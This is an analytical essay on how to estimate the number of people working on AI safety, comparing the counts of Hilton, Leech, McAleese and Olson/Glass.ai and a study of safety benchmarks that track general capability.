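In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and developers train the model to give answers that would get high ratings. RLHF fits the ordinary definition of alignment. According to *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, all the leading AI companies use some form of RLHF, and it works fairly well on current models. The essay predicts that it will fail on superhuman systems, because people will not be able to reliably judge what those systems do.

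If the harm in question is a chatbot's bad advice, a test based on a project's content would include reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It perhaps would not if the harm is loss of control over a system more capable than its supervisors. The expected effect of RLHF is even less clear, because the work may help make later systems safer but also helps sell chatbots. Stated aims don't resolve the question either, because a company can truthfully say that it uses RLHF both for safety and to improve its product. Including RLHF can greatly increase a count of company staff, since every company that sells a chatbot needs people to do this kind of work.

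The tests disagree about fairness research in another way. Someone who measures discrimination in hiring software usually isn't trying to prevent human extinction. But Leech includes parts of algorithmic fairness in his list of alignment-relevant topics studied mostly by people outside the dedicated safety community, which he took from the survey of research directions in ARCHES. Critch rates fairness research favourably because of its expected effect on AI governance, whatever the researchers intend.

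### Safety benchmarks that track general capability

Verbal arguments about overlap are hard to settle, so Ren and colleagues tried to measure it. They asked whether models do better on safety tests simply because they are more capable in general. If so, a company could train a larger model and present its higher safety scores as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

Ren and colleagues took the scores of 26 chat models on twelve benchmarks of general ability, including school mathematics, medical questions and common-sense reasoning, and put them on the same scale. They then used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for 70.8% of the variation among the models, and they used each model's value on it as its capabilities score.

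Next, they ranked the same models by their scores on each safety benchmark, counting a higher score as safer. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings is 100% if they are identical, around zero if they are unrelated, and negative if more capable models tend to be less safe.

| What the benchmark covers | Benchmark | Correlation with capabilities score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
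| answers that people prefer | LMSYS Chatbot Arena | 62.1% |
| knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| expert science questions, for research on supervising stronger models | GPQA | 77.7% |
| robustness to older kinds of misleading text | ANLI | 81.5% |
| equal treatment in decisions such as loans | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| resistance to jailbreaks written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
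| not repeating the user's preferred answer | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| lack of knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP biosecurity | −87.5% |

For comparison, the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American university admission tests, have a correlation of 81.5%. The general ability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues therefore regarded correlations below 40% as low, and concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely track general capability. They also compared safety scores with the computing power used to train the models, where they could find or estimate it, and mostly got similar results.

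By this measure, fairness research is easier to distinguish from capabilities research than work on giving people answers they prefer is, even though that work is closer to what most people mean by alignment. Only some robustness research is distinct from capabilities research. More capable models are better at handling the older attacks, which mostly consist of misleading or altered text, but they did not resist jailbreaks any better than weaker models.

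The details of a benchmark can matter more than its topic. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes some questions that don't give enough information to answer, on which a biased model may fall back on stereotypes. Scores on these questions have a −37.3% correlation with capability. For the questions that do give enough information, the correlation is 76.8%, because they mostly test whether a model can find the answer. Ren and colleagues complain that large developers such as Google DeepMind have nevertheless used results of this kind to measure safety.

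The results are good evidence that a rising safety score need not reflect any safety research. But they are a poor basis for deciding which researchers to count, because the correlations compare different models, while many projects test a new method on a single model. For example, the Brier score, a common measure of calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy), had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy across the chat models. But as Ren and colleagues acknowledge, the same score may work well for comparing calibration methods on one model.

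Successful safety research could also make its own benchmark look like a capabilities benchmark. If someone found a reliable defence against jailbreaks and the companies with the most capable models adopted it first, resistance to jailbreaks would start to rise with capability. Ren and colleagues would then advise researchers to move on to other problems. That may be good advice about future work, but finding the defence would still have been safety research.

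With only 26 models, the dividing line at 40% is also imprecise. A measured correlation of 40% is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0 to 70%. That range treats each model as an independent case, but several come from the same families, so the real uncertainty is larger. This is much less of a problem for the strongest correlations. All the correlations date from 2024, however, and Ren and colleagues recommend measuring them again as training methods change.

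The study excluded interpretability because it had no well-established benchmarks, so its method doesn't cover one of the largest areas of technical safety research. A low correlation also doesn't show that a benchmark is good, since a test that measured something irrelevant to safety could have a correlation of zero.

### Leech's estimate of the academic contribution

Leech tried to estimate how much research outside the dedicated safety community helps with aligning AGI. He defined that community as people at organisations such as the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the safety teams at DeepMind and OpenAI, and independent researchers. Perhaps a third of their work took place at universities, and he left that part out of his academic estimate to avoid counting it twice.

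His post won fourth place in the July 2020 Forum Prize of CEA, the Centre for Effective Altruism, an organisation that supports the movement from which much of the dedicated community comes. Leech started from a rough estimate that 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists were working on AI. He then needed the share of their work that was relevant to the long-term problem, which he calculated as

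relevant share = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL).

C is the share of academic AI work that goes into making systems more capable, and S is the share that goes into the safety of present systems, or short-term safety. CS is the share of capabilities work also useful for short-term safety. SL is the share of short-term safety work also useful for long-term safety, which here means controlling AGI. The formula adds the useful part of capabilities research to the useful part of safety research.

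Leech put his own guesses for these values in a spreadsheet and invited readers to replace them. With invented values of 90,000 academics, C = 0.8, CS = 0.1, S = 0.05 and SL = 0.2, capabilities research contributes 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.016, and safety research contributes 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01. The relevant share is the sum, 0.026, which is equivalent to 2,340 academics.

Leech assumed that adjacent work is 80% less effective than research aimed explicitly at AGI. He chose a high discount because he wanted a low estimate of what academics contribute. In the example, this discount reduces 2,340 to 468.

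The formula uses shares of work, so the 2,340 figure is closer to full-time equivalents than to a headcount. The 468 figure is even further from a headcount because it expresses the value of the work in terms of dedicated researchers. Adding it to a staff count would combine a measure of effectiveness with a number of people.

SL appears in both terms of the formula, so it can also be written as SL × (C × CS + S). If the other invented values stay the same, the result is 11,700 times SL.

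| SL, the share of short-term safety work that also helps with long-term safety | Relevant work, in full-time academics | After the 80% discount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 117 | 23 |
| 0.05 | 585 | 117 |
| 0.2 | 2,340 | 468 |
| 0.5 | 5,850 | 1,170 |

Nobody seems to have measured SL, and it is hard to see how anyone could before AGI exists. The result depends much more on SL than on the size of the academic field. With SL at 0.2, replacing 90,000 with either end of Leech's range gives 2,184 or 2,678, while reducing SL from 0.2 to 0.01 divides the result by 20.

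Leech relied on what he called the weak form of the mid-term safety hypothesis, which is that at least some research on current systems will transfer to AGI alignment. He listed several researchers whose public statements and choice of work suggested to him that they believed this, but he had not asked them. The hypothesis implies only that SL is greater than zero, so it is consistent with an SL of 0.01 or 0.5. Leech recognised that SL would be close to zero if short-term and long-term safety turned out to be different kinds of problem.

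To check the model, Leech looked for academic research that had already helped with AI safety. He found nine examples, including inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers what someone wants from how they behave, and adversarial training, in which developers train a model on inputs chosen to make it fail. These examples show that some past academic work was useful, but not how much of it was.

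His estimate leaves out industry, the social sciences and some advantages of universities, such as their supply of senior researchers who can train others. He thought these omissions made the estimate conservative, but it also leaves out any harm from capabilities research. An academic who makes models more powerful and slightly easier to interpret adds to the total, even if the extra power does more harm than the interpretability does good. The model therefore counts research by its content, at a discount, and doesn't measure its overall effect.

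One commenter thought almost all research by the dedicated community advanced safety more than capabilities, whereas most academic AI research was either neutral or advanced capabilities more. Ren and colleagues later built their study around progress in safety relative to capabilities, which they call differential safety progress. Including it in Leech's formula would require another term, which could be negative.

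### The objections and Leech's replies

The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris agreed with parts of the argument but thought adjacent work deserved a much larger discount. In his view, alignment probably needs focused attention, and people trying to do something else will rarely help much with its core problems. He credited the dedicated community with about 70% of the value of all safety work. He also pointed out that Leech's nine academic examples came from two decades, while Leech thought two pieces of work by the dedicated community in 2019 alone seemed more significant.

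Shlegeris thought his 70% implied a discount well above 80%, but that depends on SL. One review that Leech cites covered about 110 AI researchers who published safety work in 2019, most of them in or close to the dedicated community. If 110 dedicated researchers did 70% of the valuable work, everyone else contributed the equivalent of 47 dedicated researchers (110 × 30/70). Divided among the 2,340 academics in the example, that is 2% of a dedicated researcher's contribution each, a discount of 98%. For the 117 academics in the table's first row, it is 40% each, a discount of only 60%.

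A judgement about total value can therefore determine only the product of SL and the weight given to each academic, not their separate values. Someone who thinks little adjacent work is relevant, and then applies a large discount because most academics aren't thinking about AGI, may be making the same deduction twice.

Leech replied that he had used a headcount because it was relatively easy, and that weighting by value would clearly be better. His nine examples were ones he had come across, so he expected many more. He suspected that he and Shlegeris disagreed about how well general AI research skills carry over to alignment, and said he had tacitly assumed they carry over fairly well.

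Vojta Kovařík, whom Leech thanks for comments on the post, was unsure how much value research loses when the researcher doesn't know about existential risk. He wrote that the loss might be only 10%, but that 98% wouldn't surprise him too much. With those discounts, the 2,340 academics in the example would count as anywhere from 2,106 researchers down to 47. He regarded the lack of the right motive as the main argument against relying on academia. But he argued that even a large loss would not be a reason to ignore academics, because persuading them to work on the problem for the right reasons could then bring huge gains.

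Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, objected that most problems receive indirect help from neighbouring fields, so counting this help only for AI safety would make it look less neglected than problems for which nobody had done the same calculation. He accepted that counting it might matter when comparing AI safety with climate change, since indirect help makes more difference to a field that looks very small.

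Another commenter compared AI safety with animal welfare. Many academics study animals, and some of their findings bear on whether animals are conscious or how farms should treat them, but it would be strange to conclude that animal welfare isn't neglected. The comparison is persuasive because we expect only a small part of zoology to help farm animals. A low SL in Leech's model would represent this expectation, so the comparison is a reason to doubt high values of SL, but it doesn't show that no zoologists should be counted. The same commenter agreed that short-term and long-term safety overlap, but doubted that most of the research areas Leech listed would matter much.

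Leech replied to Todd that the ranking of problems would stay the same if indirect help were equally large for every problem. But he thought the absolute level also mattered, because people in AI safety need to know whether thousands of capable researchers are about to join them. He summed up the discussion by writing that "the numbers are wrong and the argument is sound".

That seems fair as an argument that useful academic work exists. It is less convincing for Leech's stronger claim that academia's contribution was at least of the same order as the dedicated community's, because this depends on the numbers. If SL is 0.2, the example supports the claim, since academia contributes the equivalent of 468 dedicated researchers, about four times the actual 110. If SL is 0.01, the equivalent is only 23, and the example doesn't support it. Leech didn't think his argument removed the case for working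 on AI safety, because even his larger field was extremely small compared with investment in AI capabilities.

A commenter also pointed out that some kinds of safety research can replace each other, while others are all necessary. If making advanced AI safe requires solving both robustness and alignment, another thousand people working on robustness can't make up for a lack of people working on alignment. Leech agreed and said he had not meant to suggest that dedicated research was unnecessary.

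### Whether motive should matter

The strictest counts avoid these calculations by including only people who aim directly at existential risk. David Krueger, who wrote ARCHES with Critch, objected to this approach in a 2023 comment on Hilton's LessWrong post, partly because it ignores many researchers whose work is "technically indistinguishable" from that of the people Hilton counted.

Krueger also worried about the effect on AI researchers, who were becoming more concerned about existential risk of their own accord. He feared that a narrow count would make them feel that they didn't belong and encourage an "us versus them" attitude. He thought that the people Hilton counted didn't know which research would reduce the risk most, and that whatever agreement they had probably came partly from belonging to a small community whose members mostly talk to each other.

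The possible effect on newcomers is a reason to present a total carefully, but it doesn't show that the total is wrong. The point about indistinguishable work is harder to answer. A method for detecting deception in language models is equally useful whether its developers were worried about extinction or wanted a better chatbot.

Many projects have several motives. A professor may choose a topic because she worries about advanced AI, her student may choose it because the mathematics is interesting, and the company funding it may hope for a more reliable product. Judging the project by its content avoids having to decide whose motive matters. People who use a language model to sort thousands of papers also have to choose between judging by motive and judging by content, because they have to put the test in the model's instructions.

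Aims are still worth considering because they help predict what people will do next. Suppose a method for detecting deception turns out not to work on more advanced systems. The group that cares about existential risk has reason to try something else, while the group that wants a better chatbot can carry on, since the method still works on its product. Aims are therefore the better guide to how many people will keep working on the problem as it changes, though content better indicates how much useful research already exists. Krueger's proposal allows for both. He wanted researchers to work out which kinds of research are especially useful for existential safety, build agreement about this outside their own community, and encourage more people to focus on the problem explicitly.

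A wider agreement of that kind would need academics. *The role of academia in AI safety* argues that the field needs experts in machine learning more than volunteers, and that the problem will not be solved without universities. But contact between academics and the dedicated community remains limited. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Krueger reports that many researchers think they have to work in industry to study the most advanced models. The same article describes safety researchers who expect human-level AI soon and are reluctant to spend time writing papers. A test of content is of little use for these researchers because there may be nothing to read, so anyone counting them has to rely on their employer or job title.

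## Deciding which jobs count

An organisation that works only on AI safety still employs payroll staff and may host dozens of trainees. A company that sells chatbots employs some people who study deceptive models and others who stop customers from misusing the product. A count therefore needs rules about jobs as well as research. Hilton's rules, published in the notes to his estimate of 400 people for 80,000 Hours, are a good starting point because they are strict.

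### Hilton's rules

Hilton left out people who were still training for the field. A physics graduate taking a machine learning course to prepare for alignment work would count only once she started that work.

He included researchers, engineers and other staff who seemed to work directly on technical safety or on strategy and governance. He left out engineers whose systems are only incidentally useful for safety, though he admitted this boundary was uncertain. He counted only time spent on potentially existential risks.

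Hilton also excluded people whose work might affect the risk from AI indirectly, such as those improving how institutions make decisions, preventing war between great powers, or building effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. A diplomat who eases tension between the United States and China may do more to prevent a reckless AI race than most governance researchers, but counting her would mean also counting thousands of her colleagues who never think about AI.

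Excluding indirect work leaves out an organiser who recruits students for effective altruism in general. An organiser who recruits students only for AI safety would presumably count among the complementary roles, even if both send the same number of people into the field.

### Researchers, engineers and policy staff

Every count includes researchers, who usually make up most of the total. About three quarters of Hilton's 400 worked on technical safety, and the rest were in strategy and governance research or advocacy. The case for including engineers is nearly as strong, since experiments on large models need people who can write and run the code. But an engineer who keeps a computing cluster working may serve both the safety team and the product team on the same day. Hilton's rule about time handles this in principle, but outsiders rarely know how an engineer's time is divided.

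Research managers are also hard to classify, because a good one may do no research and still get more done than another researcher would. They are scarce, too. John Teichman of MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, interviewed hiring managers and concluded that a shortage of experienced researchers forces organisations to choose recruits who need little supervision. A headcount that counts a new graduate and a senior manager equally can rise quickly while this shortage gets worse.

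Policy staff do more varied work. Some write legal research or advise legislators, while others lobby, draft a company's internal rules or check that the company follows the law. They belong in the count because regulation may determine how carefully companies build AI, and someone has to work out what it should require. The argument against counting all of them is that a job in AI policy can serve almost any purpose. One critic complained that the 80,000 Hours job board recommended jobs at leading AI companies that looked more like lobbying or engineering support than safety work. A company lobbyist might support one safety bill and oppose another, so her job title isn't enough to decide whether she counts.

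### Advocates

Advocates try to persuade governments or the public to act on the risk. Hilton counted them, and McAleese's 2025 total also includes campaign groups. Including them seems right in a count of direct work, because someone advocating for a treaty on advanced AI is as clearly trying to reduce the risk as a researcher is. There is less reason to include them in a count meant to show how much research is under way.

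Volunteers make advocacy hard to count. Suppose a campaign has five full-time paid organisers and 500 supporters who each give it two hours a week. A headcount of everyone involved is 505. In full-time equivalents, based on a 40-hour week, the supporters add 25 posts, for a total of 30. A count based on the group's staff page would include only the five organisers.

### Trainees and fellows

Hilton excludes trainees. This rule is easy to apply to someone taking an online course but much harder to apply to a research fellow, who typically spends a few months working with an experienced researcher. Fellows are still learning, but many run real experiments, and a paper by a fellow may be as useful as one by a permanent employee.

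The choice matters more now than when Hilton made his estimate. One estimate from spring 2026 was that 2,000 to 2,500 people would complete technical research fellowships that year, and perhaps several hundred more would complete governance programmes. Assuming for illustration that each programme lasts three months, 2,250 technical fellows would be equivalent to about 560 full-time posts over the year. That is about half of McAleese's total of 1,100, whereas a headcount of the same fellows would be about twice his total.

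Adding fellows to a staff count can also count some people twice. Someone who finishes a fellowship in June and joins a research organisation in September appears in both figures for the year. MATS reports that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety, so the overlap could be large. But MATS is one of the most prestigious programmes, and others may place a smaller share of their fellows.

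If a funder wants to know how much work gets done, it is probably best to count fellows for the months they spend on research. If the question is how many people have made a career in the field, it is better to leave fellows out until they have a job.

### Complementary roles

Hilton's figure of 800 people in complementary roles is rounded from 770 full-time equivalents, nearly twice the 400 he counted as direct. His 90% interval ran from 2 to 2,357, which gives a combined total of 402 to 2,757 if the number of direct workers is held at 400.

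The interval is wide largely because of how he made the estimate. He picked organisations that had enough researchers listed in AI Watch, a database of people and organisations in the field. For each one, he compared the number of researchers in 2022 with the number of staff, then used the average ratio to estimate support staff across the field.

A simplified version of the calculation shows how sensitive the result is. If *r* is the share of staff who do direct work, then

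support staff = direct staff × (1/*r* − 1).

| Share of staff who do direct work | Support staff for 400 direct workers |
| --- | --- |
| 90% | 44 |
| 50% | 400 |
| 34% | 776 |
| 20% | 1,600 |

On this version, the bottom of Hilton's interval would require one support worker for every 200 direct workers, and the top about six support workers for each direct one. Neither ratio is believable as an average for the whole field, so the interval mainly reflects poor data. The database may also have inflated the estimate, because an employee it doesn't list as a researcher could be an engineer or policy analyst already counted among the 400.

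So the figure of 770 is weak evidence about the number of support staff, but the reasons for counting them don't depend on it. An organisation without a good head of operations may be unable to hire more researchers, however much money it has. People who hire for the field report that these posts are among the hardest to fill, because most candidates have management experience or knowledge of AI safety but not both.

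An accountant is different, because a safety organisation can hire one from any other industry. A funder worried about shortages could therefore include programme managers, who usually need to know the field, and leave out finance and legal staff. This rule would be awkward to apply in small organisations, where the same person may run the fellowship programme and pay the invoices.

### Grantmakers

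Grantmakers decide which projects get money. Julian Hazell, who used to make grants at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), estimated that 30 to 60 grantmakers work on AI safety worldwide and together distribute hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Coefficient Giving probably supplies more than half of the field's philanthropic money.

A grantmaker does no direct research, which is a reason to treat the job as complementary. But she needs to understand the research well enough to spot a bad proposal, and her decisions can determine what a dozen other people work on. McAleese counted 15 posts at Open Philanthropy, while Hilton's rules don't mention grantmakers. Including them has little effect on the total, since even 60 grantmakers would add only about 5% to McAleese's 1,100.

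### Safety staff inside AI companies

Company staff affect the total more, and authors disagree more about which of them to count. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* names four areas in which the company says it must prepare quickly for more capable models. One is alignment, and almost everyone would count its researchers. The others are security, which protects models from theft and sabotage; safeguards, which prevent dangerous use; and policy.

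Safeguards work overlaps with what internet companies call trust and safety, which means stopping users from abusing a product. At Anthropic, the Safeguards team tests models with outside experts on a range of policy topics. This is a form of red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. A red-teamer is clearly working on catastrophic risk when checking whether a model gives useful help with a biological weapon, but not when checking whether it helps with credit card fraud.

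The same team may do both. In July 2026 Anthropic was recruiting analysts with expertise in nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber risks. OECD's *Anthropic Hires AI Safety Experts to Prevent Catastrophic Misuse* (2026), an AI-generated summary, puts the number of specialist posts at 32 and includes financial fraud among the risks they cover. Applying Hilton's rule would mean finding out how each of the 32 specialists spends their time.

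Past experience in safety is a poor test of which jobs count. According to the recruitment post *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic*, applicants for its Safeguards team needed a strong background in machine learning but no specific experience in safety. A headcount limited to people with a history in the field would miss these recruits, although they would be working to prevent severe misuse from their first day.

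Andrea Vallone's career shows how a person can move in or out of a count while still working on AI safety in the broad sense. At OpenAI she led research on how models should respond to users who show signs of emotional dependency or mental health problems. She then joined Anthropic's alignment team, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*. Hilton would probably have excluded her work on emotional dependency, because it concerns serious harm to individuals and not existential risk, but he might well have included her after the move.

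### The count of 373

The count that Olson published in March 2026 used a broad rule. It covered people who align AI tools with human values, keep them secure or prevent them from driving users into psychosis, according to Mint's reprint of her column. After the companies declined to tell Olson how many people worked on safety, she turned to Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources for staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI.

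Glass.ai also included some people with generic titles such as "member of technical staff", fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounties, which reward people for reporting flaws. The column describes the 373 as working full time on safety, but people often take part in bug bounties occasionally and from outside the company. Any such outsiders would be counted in the 373 but not in the workforce of more than 11,000 that Mint compares it with.

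The column gives no percentage, and the 3.4% is slightly too high because it treats the workforce as exactly 11,000. For Anthropic alone, the column gives 119 safety staff. The company had roughly 2,300 employees at the end of 2025, according to Observer's *The 14 Executives Now Driving Anthropic’s Future After Its Labs Buildout* (2026). Safety staff therefore made up about 5% of its workforce, or less if the company kept growing before March.

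These shares can fall without anyone leaving a safety team. Epoch AI found that, over a year, sales and related jobs rose from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's vacancies and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's. If Anthropic hired 1,000 salespeople and kept its 119 safety staff, the safety share would drop from 5.2% to 3.6%. That drop would reflect the company becoming more commercial.

Staff numbers are also an imperfect measure of results, as two of Olson's examples suggest. One person was the main author of the long document that sets out how Anthropic's models should behave, and a core team of about a dozen did most of DeepMind's Nobel-winning work on protein folding. Olson uses these cases to argue that companies get a lot of publicity from small humanitarian efforts. They also show that a small team can do important work, though a company may still need hundreds of people to watch for misuse.

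### Why McAleese's company figures are lower

McAleese had counted far fewer company staff in September 2025. He listed 90 full-time equivalents in technical safety at four companies, and another 20 in governance at two of them.

| Company | McAleese, technical (FTE) | McAleese, governance (FTE) | Glass.ai for Olson (people) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 40 | not listed | 119 |
| Google DeepMind | 30 | 10 | no separate figure |
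| OpenAI | 15 | 10 | no separate figure |
| xAI | not listed | not listed | no separate figure |
| Meta | 5 | not listed | not covered |
| Total | 90 | 20 | 373 |

McAleese's total is 105 without Meta, which Glass.ai didn't cover. Glass.ai's figure of 373 is about 3.6 times as large. Using 373 instead of 105 would raise McAleese's worldwide total by 24%, from 1,100 to 1,368, although the new total would mix full-time equivalents with people.

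The two counts cover different roles. When a reader was surprised by the low figures for Anthropic and Google DeepMind, McAleese explained that he had estimated how many people it took to produce their research agendas and published work. He included teams that worked full time on technical safety or interpretability. This method captures researchers who publish but can easily miss people who block dangerous requests, since their work may never appear in a paper. His governance list also omits Anthropic, which has policy staff. After another reader pointed out the gap, he promised to add more companies.

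Growth between September and March could explain part of the difference. Observer reports that Anthropic's workforce more than doubled within months to reach its size at the end of 2025. If its safety teams had also doubled, McAleese's 40 would have become 80, and counting more jobs as safety work would only have to explain the other 39. Nobody outside the company knows whether the safety teams grew that fast, and McAleese said his figures might have been too low.

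OpenAI's low figure may partly reflect earlier departures. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher there, told Fortune (2024) that the company was increasingly marginalising people who focused mainly on AGI safety and preparedness. In 2023, OpenAI promised its Superalignment team a fifth of its computing power, but it dissolved the team within a year. Outsiders can't tell from this how many of the team's members left and how many continued similar work elsewhere in the company.

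Other differences can't be settled from public information. Glass.ai's method depends on what employees write about themselves, and many people at these companies have titles that don't indicate what they work on. Outsiders can't tell, for example, how much time a "member of technical staff" spends on safety. The column also doesn't separate employees from fellows and bug bounty participants, so a reader can't remove the groups that Hilton or McAleese would leave out.

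### What the companies say

The companies could settle much of this by publishing figures for each team, but have given only general statements. OpenAI told Olson it had large and growing teams working on safety, and Google DeepMind said an extensive team across the company contributed to safety. xAI did not reply. Anthropic said its main teams all included safety work and that 119 "materially understates" the number of people whose day job is reducing risks from advanced AI.

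In July 2026 an Anthropic spokesperson said that hundreds of employees were assessing risks and fixing weaknesses, according to Arab 48's *أنثروبيك" توظّف خبراء لمنع "كلود" من تقديم إرشادات لصنع الأسلحة* (2026). That implies at least 200, which fits the company's objection to the figure of 119. But the description could include people who repair ordinary software flaws, and Anthropic had four more months to hire.

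Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, describes a company-wide effort that began in early April. Anthropic temporarily moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers moved from model training to safeguards and security. The engineers had to meet set criteria before returning to their old jobs, and most teams had done so by early summer.

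Adding all 150 to the 119 would more than double Anthropic's safety staff, to 269. A headcount in May could include all of them, but one in August should leave most of them out. Over a full year, they would amount to about 38 full-time posts if each spent three months on the work, and fewer if only the security work counted.

Whether they count at all depends on their tasks. Protecting a model from theft could keep a dangerous system away from terrorists, so Hilton might have accepted some of the security work as direct. Reliability work often means keeping a service running, and privacy work usually concerns customer data, so neither would normally meet his rule. McAleese's method would probably miss all 150 because they weren't producing safety research. Glass.ai's definition covers security, but it might miss engineers on a three-month assignment because they have little reason to update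 their LinkedIn profiles.

| Job at an AI company | Hilton, direct work | McAleese, company entries | Glass.ai for Olson |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alignment researcher | yes | yes | yes |
| Researcher on emotional dependency | probably not | probably not | yes |
| Tester for help with biological weapons | yes, for time spent on existential risk | only on a full-time technical safety team | yes |
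| Security engineer protecting models | arguable | probably not | yes |
| Product engineer moved briefly to reliability | no | no | probably not |
| Outside participant in a bug bounty | only for time spent on existential risk | no | yes |

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote at the end of November 2026 that the company had already transferred dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. More than 100 others, including senior team leaders, would follow, as Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. That second group alone is larger than McAleese's technical figure for all four companies. Many of these people could count as direct workers under Hilton's rules, depending on how many work on alignment and how many on general security, but the announcement doesn't include that breakdown.

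Amodei also wants the law to require independent evaluators inside AI companies, with access similar to an employee's. They would judge whether safety practices were adequate, and could probably also find out who works on safety and for how much of the week. Anyone counting the field would then have to decide which organisation to count the evaluators under, since they would work at one but be employed by another, and both might list them as staff.

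## Counting staff at a list of organisations

The commonest way to count AI safety workers is to list the organisations that employ them. Whoever is counting finds out how many people work at each one, guesses how much of their time goes to safety, and adds up the results:

total = (staff at organisation 1 × safety share) + (staff at organisation 2 × safety share) + …

At an organisation that works only on AI safety, the share of staff time spent on safety is close to 100%, and its website may be enough to count its staff. The share is harder to estimate for a university centre that studies many effects of AI. A centre with 40 staff adds 10 full-time posts to the total if they spend a quarter of their time on safety and 30 if they spend three quarters, and outsiders can't easily tell which figure is right.

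### How McAleese made his lists

McAleese called counting staff at a list of organisations an "organizational estimate" in his first count, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*. He considered web pages that named all of an organisation's researchers the most reliable source, followed by people who worked there, then names on publications and forum posts, and finally LinkedIn's employee figures. Each row of his table had a best guess and a 95% range. For DeepMind's technical staff, he estimated 20 full-time researchers, with a range of 5 to 60.

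Some people belong to none of the listed organisations, so McAleese added a row for them. At first he counted authors on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research. A reader pointed out that this counted several leading authors twice, because they worked at organisations already in the table. McAleese then looked up each author from a period of about six months and settled on 80 people outside the listed organisations, 29% of his technical total of 277.

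His range for that total was 99 to 558. He got it by adding up all the lower bounds and all the upper bounds, which would be right if every guess were wrong in the same direction. If the errors were independent, some would cancel out, and the usual approximation would be

margin = √(d₁² + d₂² + …),

where each *d* is the distance from a row's guess to its bound. That gives a range of about 200 to 375. The real uncertainty is probably somewhere between the two, since McAleese had different information about each organisation but applied the same idea of safety work to all of them. Neither range allows for organisations he never found.

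For *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), McAleese used Google Search and Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web and writes reports, to look for organisations. Ryan Kidd of MATS also shared data with him. McAleese then visited the organisations' websites. To estimate staff numbers, he looked at team pages, LinkedIn and published work, then made what he called "an intuitive guess". The 2025 tables have no ranges and no row for other people.

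As first published, the technical list had 70 organisations, with 620 FTE at the 68 that were still active. The non-technical list had 45 organisations and 489 FTE. McAleese later changed the FTE totals to 604 and 500, so the combined total still rounds to 1,100.

Six organisations account for 210 of the 604 technical posts: the British AI Security Institute (50), Anthropic (40), METR (31), Google DeepMind (30), Apart Research (30) and Goodfire, an interpretability company (29). A bad guess about one of these can change the total as much as leaving out ten small research groups.

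### People the list misses

A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) objected that McAleese had only counted people at AI safety organisations. He thought this considerably underestimated the field, because many people do safety work at places that don't describe themselves that way. He knew this was true of universities, where he worked, and expected it to be true elsewhere. Some employees of the listed organisations do other things, but he expected the count to have missed more safety workers than it wrongly included.

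McAleese agreed, and gave the example of someone who calls herself a language model researcher and splits her time between ordinary benchmarks and new alignment methods. His count would miss her, and he said he might add an "other" category to reduce the problem. The CHAI researcher replied that he also meant people who work on safety more or less full time but don't use the label or belong to a safety organisation. Adding part-time contributors to the count would still leave these people out.

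University groups account for roughly 130 of the list's 604 active technical posts, but most of these groups appear under the name of a well-known professor or centre. A machine learning professor with two students working on jailbreaks would probably not appear. If people outside the listed groups still made up 29% of technical workers, as in McAleese's 2022 table, the technical total would be about 850. There is no particular reason to think the share stayed the same, but it is unlikely to have dropped to zero.

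Another reader noticed that McAleese's new figures for past years were consistently higher than his old ones. If each update adds people who had already been working on safety for years, the current figure is probably too low as well. The reader suggested an undercount of 50 to 100%, which would put the technical total between about 900 and 1,200. McAleese replied that he had added organisations and also changed how he estimated their past staff. Part of the increase came from the new method rather than from people he had missed, so the reader's percentages are probably too high.

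The CHAI researcher said the technical list was missing many Chinese groups, including some that explicitly call their work AI safety. The list has one research group in China, Yaodong Yang's at Peking University, with 10 posts. The non-technical list covers China somewhat better, with entries such as the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (5) and the China AI Safety and Development Association (10).

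Publication data suggest that the technical gap is large. *Still a drop in the bucket*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at CSET, ranks China second in the world for AI safety articles. For 2019 to 2024, ETO counted 588 articles with an author from Tsinghua University and 494 with one from the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Both had more than MIT (452) and Stanford (445), but neither Chinese institution is on McAleese's list.

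Article counts can't be converted directly into numbers of posts, and ETO may define safety more broadly than McAleese does. ETO also counts only articles with an English title or abstract, so it probably misses some Chinese work. Even so, one group with 10 posts, under 2% of the technical total, seems unlikely to represent China's share of the field.

Another reader thought dozens of organisations doing at least some safety work were missing, and McAleese said he had never come across the ones this reader listed. A different reader pointed to the large social science literature on AI governance as an omission. Adding everyone who writes about governance would make the count too high, since much of that literature has little to do with catastrophic risk.

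### Who belongs on the list

Unlike McAleese's first count, his 2025 post does not define AI safety or give a rule for inclusion, and the CHAI researcher suggested adding one. In his replies, McAleese said he had included organisations that focus on AGI safety or contribute significantly to it, along with non-technical work such as governance and advocacy. When a reader asked whether he meant only misalignment, he said the technical organisations work on various risks, including misuse.

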